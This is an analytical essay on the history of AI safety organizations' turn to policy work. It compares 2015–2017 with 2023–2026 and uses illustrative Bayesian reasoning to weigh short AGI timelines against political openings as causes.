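Max Tegmark was still president of FLI in 2023. In its pause letter that year, FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the companies did not agree quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

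Unlike the Puerto Rico letter of 2015, which asked researchers to do more of something they already valued, the pause letter asked companies to give up something they badly wanted and governments to force them if necessary. It also called for new regulatory agencies, the tracking of powerful AI systems and large collections of chips, independent audits, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Three weeks later, FLI published a longer set of policy recommendations.

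In the pause letter, FLI justified its call by saying that AI systems were already becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and that laboratories were caught in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. The letter gives no date for AGI, but a six-month pause makes sense only if the next few systems might be dangerous, so FLI's urgency clearly had something to do with how fast AI was improving.

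The letter also quotes the Asilomar principle that advanced AI should be planned for and managed with care, and says this was not happening. FLI had spent years encouraging developers to cooperate voluntarily. By 2023 it could see that they were racing anyway, as Musk had told the governors they would. Disappointment with voluntary principles would have given FLI a reason to turn to governments even if its AGI timelines had stayed the same.

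The signatories of the pause letter included Musk, Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had all endorsed the Asilomar principles. Yann LeCun, who had signed the Puerto Rico letter, refused to sign this one. FLI was therefore willing to lose part of its earlier coalition. No leading company paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

FLI began trying to influence law on general-purpose AI systems, meaning those with many possible uses, before ChatGPT was released. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and FLI soon argued that the law should cover these systems. Leicht describes their inclusion as safety advocates' main goal for the Act. FLI also became much richer in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

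These earlier steps complicate the comparison. In 2021 FLI had a bill to amend and enough money to hire people to work on it, neither of which it had in 2016. The policy turn began in Europe while a legislature was considering a specific law, then became much more public and ambitious eight days after GPT-4's release. The European start fits the view that FLI needed a political opening, but the timing of the later change points more toward the new technology.

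### Open Philanthropy's shorter timelines

Open Philanthropy's staff published timelines before public interest surged, so their estimates help establish the order of events. In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the organization's main report on AI timelines, put the chance at about 15%. In August 2022 she raised it to 35% and moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040.

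Cotra and Karnofsky were giving personal judgments, so the figures don't form a single series. But Cotra's forecast clearly shortened. She published the new one more than three months before ChatGPT's release, so the political attention of 2023 cannot have caused her to change it.

Public requests for regulation came later. In April 2023, Muehlhauser published 12 policy ideas, which he presented as his own views. Open Philanthropy itself did not call for a pause, so its turn to policy is less visible than MIRI's or FLI's if judged only by public demands.

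Open Philanthropy was also paying for people who could influence policy directly. By the fall of 2023 it was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places fellows with technical knowledge in congressional offices and federal agencies. It had started this work in 2019 with CSET, when it expected advanced AI to take longer to arrive. Karnofsky took leave in March 2023 to work directly on AI safety, with a particular interest in safety standards for AI companies.

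Open Philanthropy first increased its spending on governance. At least one leading forecaster there then shortened their timelines, and a staff member publicly proposed strict rules only after the political opening and the new research on chips. Shorter timelines may have made those rules seem more necessary, but Open Philanthropy had started building the institutions behind them when it still thought it probably had decades to prepare.

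## What the comparison can and cannot show

MIRI, FLI and Open Philanthropy each had several reasons to change course by 2023, which limits what the contrast with 2015–2017 can prove. The contrast relies on what John Stuart Mill, in 1843, called the method of difference. If something happens in one case but not in another, and the cases differ in only one respect, that difference must be at least part of the cause. A gardener who fertilizes one of two identical seedlings can credit the fertilizer if that seedling grows taller, but not if she also moved it into the sun.

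To credit shorter timelines with the turn of 2023 in this way, 2015–2017 would have to resemble 2023 in everything else that affects policy work. It differed in at least six other ways:

| | 2015–2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Political opening | A White House inquiry and warnings from famous people | Hearings, an executive order and an international summit |
| Proposals | Fund safety research; encourage developers to cooperate | License large training runs; track chips; pause |
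| Staff | One large group working on strategy | Several research centers, a Washington think tank and fellows in government |
| Money | About $6.6 million for the entire field in 2016 | An average of $11 million a year for CSET alone |
| Products | AlphaGo, which the public could only watch | ChatGPT, which anyone could try |
| Hope for technical solutions | MIRI thought research was the best way to learn what to do | MIRI considered its main research program largely a failure |

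Each of these differences would have made policy work more attractive in 2023 even if nobody's timelines had changed. The same people led MIRI in both periods, so comparing MIRI across them removes differences in leadership, but most of the differences in the table remain.

Some of the differences are also related to timelines. MIRI lost hope in research partly because it expected to have less time. If that loss of hope then pushed MIRI into policy, shorter timelines indirectly helped cause the turn. A historian who compared two organizations with equally little hope but different timelines, and found that they behaved alike, would miss this indirect effect.

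The comparison is better at showing that a factor was insufficient, because a single counterexample can establish that. The elite attention of 2015–2017 did not produce a broad policy turn within those three years, so attention of that kind was not sufficient to produce one that quickly.

### A calculation with invented numbers

An imperfect comparison can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how strong that evidence is. A fact favors whichever explanation made it more likely, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. The probabilities below are illustrative, not measured.

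Suppose someone is undecided between two explanations of why organizations turn to policy. In the timelines explanation, they do so when they expect dangerous AI soon. In the opportunity explanation, they do so when officials are willing to listen. Hardly anyone in the safety organizations publicly expected AGI soon in 2015–2017, so the timelines explanation makes the absence of a turn likely, say 0.8. If the political opening was large, the opportunity explanation makes the absence unlikely, say 0.2. With even odds at the start, the probability of the timelines explanation becomes:

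0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

But if the opening was shallow, organizations that respond to opportunity had much less to respond to, and the probability of no turn under the opportunity explanation might be 0.6 instead of 0.2. The same calculation then gives the timelines explanation a probability of only 57%. The safety organizations' behavior would provide hardly any evidence for that explanation, instead of fairly strong evidence, even though the behavior itself is unchanged.

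Most of the argument therefore depends on how deep the opening was. Calling it shallow because no turn followed would use the same fact twice. The Monmouth polls and the counts of congressional activity are more useful because they measure interest in AI separately from what the safety organizations did about it. They suggest the opening was much shallower than in 2023, so the 57% figure is closer to correct than the 80% figure.

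There is also a combined explanation, in which a turn requires both short timelines and an opening. It makes the absence of a turn very likely in 2015–2017, say 0.9, because at least one of the requirements was missing. If all three explanations start with equal probability, the results are as follows:

| Explanation | Start | After no turn, if the opening was large | After no turn, if the opening was shallow |
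|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 33% | 42% | 35% |
| Opportunity | 33% | 11% | 26% |
| Both required | 33% | 47% | 39% |

The combined explanation does best in both cases, but its lead over timelines alone comes entirely from choosing 0.9 instead of 0.8, so it deserves little weight. The earlier period is strong evidence against opportunity alone if the opening was large, but it barely distinguishes the other two explanations. The probability that timelines matter, alone or together with an opening, rises from 67% to 89% if the opening was large, but only to 74% if it was shallow.

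The turn of 2023 adds almost nothing to this. Timelines were short and the opening was deep, so all three explanations predict a turn.

### Four combinations of timelines and openings

To separate the explanations, we need periods in which timelines and openings did not change together. The table below sorts the periods by both. "Short" means that many people in the safety organizations expected AGI within roughly ten years, and the openings are mainly in the US federal government.

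| | Shallow or closed opening | Deep opening |
|---|---|---|
| **Long timelines** | 2015–2017: research and few public demands; most of 2018–2022: slow growth of governance research | No clear case |
| **Short timelines** | MIRI in 2021–2022: no priority for policy; 2025 to spring 2026: policy work continues | 2023: broad policy turn; second half of 2026: large election spending |

The two periods people usually compare are in opposite corners of the table. All three explanations predict no policy turn when timelines are long and the opening is shallow, and all three predict one when timelines are short and the opening is deep. For someone who thinks the 2015–2017 opening was deep, that period belongs in the top right cell, where its lack of a turn would count against the opportunity explanation. The same judgment about the depth of that opening accounts for the difference between 80% and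 57%.

The top right cell is otherwise empty because officials have never been ready to act on AGI while the field thought it was decades away. The closest case is Europe in 2021, when FLI began working to amend the EU's AI Act while Open Philanthropy's main published forecast still had a median of about 2050. This case supports the opportunity explanation, but it involved only one organization and one law, which mostly concerned existing AI.

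The years 2018–2022 fit poorly into any one cell. Governance institutions grew while most forecast timelines were still long, but by 2022 some leading forecasters had shortened theirs, and Congress was discussing AI more often. The growth of those institutions counts against a strict timelines explanation only if research centers and advisory work count as a policy turn.

The timelines explanation and the combined one make different predictions for the bottom left cell. If expecting dangerous AI soon is enough to cause a policy turn, organizations should turn to policy even when officials ignore them. MIRI expected dangerous AI soon in 2021–2022 but did not turn to policy. Suppose the probability of MIRI not turning was 0.4 under the timelines explanation and 0.8 under each of the others. Starting from the shallow-opening results, the probability of the timelines explanation then drops from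 35% to 21%, while opportunity rises to 32% and the combined explanation to 47%. But MIRI was one research institute with an unusually gloomy view of politics, so a stronger test would involve many organizations.

### Policy work when Washington lost interest

Something like that test took place in 2025. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and then, at a summit in Paris early that year, Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." The summit was part of the same series as the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit but was called the AI Action Summit, as Whittlestone notes in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*. In December 2025 Trump also issued an order on overriding state AI laws, according to *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, a client note from the law firm Lathrop GPM.

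In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht explains why methods that worked in 2023 stopped working. Advocates had often been among the first people to explain AI to a politician, and they could include their warnings in the explanation. By 2025 politicians believed, sometimes wrongly, that they already understood AI. They could also look up which side an expert had taken on California's SB 1047. Republicans associated safety policy with President Biden, while Democrats did little to defend it. Voters supported safety rules when pollsters asked, but did not rank them among their priorities.

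Leicht traces the lack of public backing partly to an early decision to build an elite movement with little reach among ordinary people. The organizations that gathered at Puerto Rico and Asilomar worked this way. If Leicht is right, elite attention had a drawback that became visible only later, when the elites changed.

Expected AI timelines had not lengthened when the politics changed. Leicht thought it was a bad moment for safety advocates to rethink their strategy because "crunch-time is now." The timelines explanation therefore predicts that policy work would continue, while the other two predict that it would shrink.

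Non-technical AI safety work mostly continued. McAleese's count for 2025 includes about 500 people doing it, though one year's figure cannot show whether that number was rising or falling. The Center for AI Policy, however, a small group that had drafted legislation and promoted it in Congress, failed to raise enough money to keep going.

Much of the discussion was about how advocates could redirect their work. Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, suggested that they make better arguments to officials and the public, and look for policies that would reduce AI risk while serving goals governments already had. Preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, for example, would appeal even to a government that cared only about national security. She also wanted people to draft regulations that had no chance of passing yet, to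 have them ready if "a stunning new capability or a high-profile AI failure" revived interest.

Leicht was more skeptical of small adjustments. Some advocates hoped to win over Republicans by talking about AI "security" instead of safety, but Leicht expected officials to notice that the proposals were the same. He also advised against chasing victories in state legislatures, because opponents would use every unpopular state law against the movement. He thought a Texas law was unlikely to have much effect on how advanced AI turned out.

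This disagreement was about how to do policy work, and there was hardly any such work in 2016. Officials in Washington were at least as indifferent to extinction risk in 2025 as in 2016, yet the safety organizations behaved very differently. That favors the timelines explanation, but less strongly than it seems to, because an organization that has hired lobbyists and analysts doesn't dismiss them as soon as an election goes badly. Continuing policy work is easier than starting it, so an opening might be necessary to begin a turn to policy but not to sustain it.

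2025 is also a poor example of short timelines with no policy opening, because some openings remained. The EU had passed its AI Act, and advocates were still working on how it would apply to the most advanced models. Leicht wrote at the end of 2024 that Britain's new Labour government had kept most of its predecessor's commitments on AI safety. Several American states were considering AI laws, which is why the federal government wanted to override them. An organization that followed opportunity could have moved its effort from Washington to Brussels or Sacramento.

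### Election money and the reopening of 2026

New kinds of political work are more informative than old programs that kept running, and in the 2026 midterm elections the field spent money on candidates, which it had not attempted in 2015–2017. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates of both parties, about seven times Farquhar's estimate of what the whole field spent in 2016. One group, the Guardrails Alliance, had raised $11.7 million with backing from tech workers.

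The sum depends on which groups count as part of the field. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, gives $44.4 million for super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Her figure combines safety groups with populist groups that oppose the AI industry's power. She puts the Guardrails Alliance among the populists, but Curi calls it a safety group. Groups that wanted lighter rules spent $27.9 million.

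Donors told Curi they gave because they feared that money from the AI industry would frighten candidates into silence. That reason fits neither the timelines explanation nor the opportunity explanation very well. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, began giving after he saw an industry-backed super PAC raise money. He had watched the crypto industry influence candidates' positions in 2024 and did not want a repeat. Nobody in 2016 faced an AI industry that spent tens of millions of dollars on elections, so organized opposition is another difference between the periods.

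The timing also makes the election money hard to assign to one cell of the table, because Washington's attitude had changed by October. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called a fundamental shift from his hands-off approach. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instructs agencies to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

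Interest in AI rules grew quickly over the following months:

- In August the administration completed the voluntary arrangement but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.
- In September Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and the power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported. The same week, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill in what Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described as a reaction to panic about AI.
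- In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).
- In December leading AI companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

By then Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. Hashim and his colleagues thought this would in effect formalize the administration's existing practice, only six months after the June order had disclaimed mandatory licensing.

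The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast a company's models become more capable. In 2017, Musk wanted an agency with a similar power but offered no draft law.

Congress also changed its approach to state AI laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would have overridden these laws for three years, and a safety group complained that the plan did too little about advanced AI. The September Senate draft would also have overridden state laws, but none of the three December bills would override a stronger state law.

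This opening has limits. Congress had not passed any of the bills, and only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor. Most of that act's provisions would take effect after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues considered far too long given how fast AI was advancing. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), staff at the federal center that tests AI models had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center was meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department.

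Public interest was also broader than concern about extinction. In an exit poll, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as a major or crucial influence on their choice for Congress. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living, and that AI's effect on the results is unclear. By Gage's count, voters also rejected the industry's position in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, but a person can vote against a data center because of noise or electricity prices without an opinion about AGI.

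The events of 2025–2026 therefore show that a policy turn can survive the loss of the opening that accompanied it, but not that short timelines would have started one without an opening. Some of the people who carried on in 2025 also expected interest to return, so they too may have been responding to a future opportunity.

### Can short timelines create an opening?

The calculation above treats timelines and openings as separate causes, but people who think dangerous AI is near have a strong reason to alarm officials, and if they succeed, they create an opening. For example, Leicht credits prominent safety advocates' repeated meetings with Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister in 2023, for the Bletchley Park summit and Britain's institute for testing advanced AI.

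Leicht's account is consistent with the advocates seeking out Sunak either because their timelines had shortened or because ministers had suddenly become curious about ChatGPT. In the first case, the British opening was partly an effect of short timelines and shouldn't be treated as a rival explanation. In the second, the opening came before the advocates' approach.

Advocates' beliefs are not always enough, however. Their timelines were short in 2025 too, and the White House ignored them. A model seems to have changed the White House's position in 2026. Cameron reports that Anthropic's Mythos, which the company considered too dangerous to release to the public, helped inspire an earlier draft order on AI safety. Trump backed away from that draft but signed the June order soon afterward. Officials could worry about what Mythos might do to computer systems without having a view on when AGI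 would arrive. Nothing in 2016 could have had that effect, since AlphaGo could only play Go.

Progress in AI can thus both shorten timelines and create a policy opening. This would explain why so few cases fall in the table's two informative cells. Long timelines with a deep opening would require officials to become alarmed while AI still seemed far from dangerous. Short timelines with no opening may not last, because politicians eventually notice the progress that convinced researchers. More years of history may therefore not separate the two causes much better than the existing ones do.

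### Accounts written afterward

Most explanations of the 2023 turn were given after it had happened. Organizations usually publish strategy updates when they change direction but seldom explain why they carry on as before, so the record contains many more reasons for turning to policy than for staying out of it. MIRI and FHI's July 2016 submissions to the White House are valuable partly because they explain why both organizations opposed broad regulation, and were written before either could know how people would later judge that advice.

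Essays from 2025, when the policy opening had closed, show how much an opening's apparent size depends on when someone describes it. Leicht wrote that governments had "pretty much shut the door" on a lasting consensus about AI safety, and saw little hope that Democrats would make it a priority in 2026 or 2028. But in November 2026 Senate Democrats were debating how to regulate AI quickly in the next Congress, and one senator had proposed a select committee, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Whittlestone had allowed for such a reversal. As of December 2026, the apparent end of the opening in early 2025 looks like an interruption of less than a year and a half.

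The earlier period's boundaries are open to the same doubt, because a history ending in 2019 instead of 2017 would also include GovAI and CSET.
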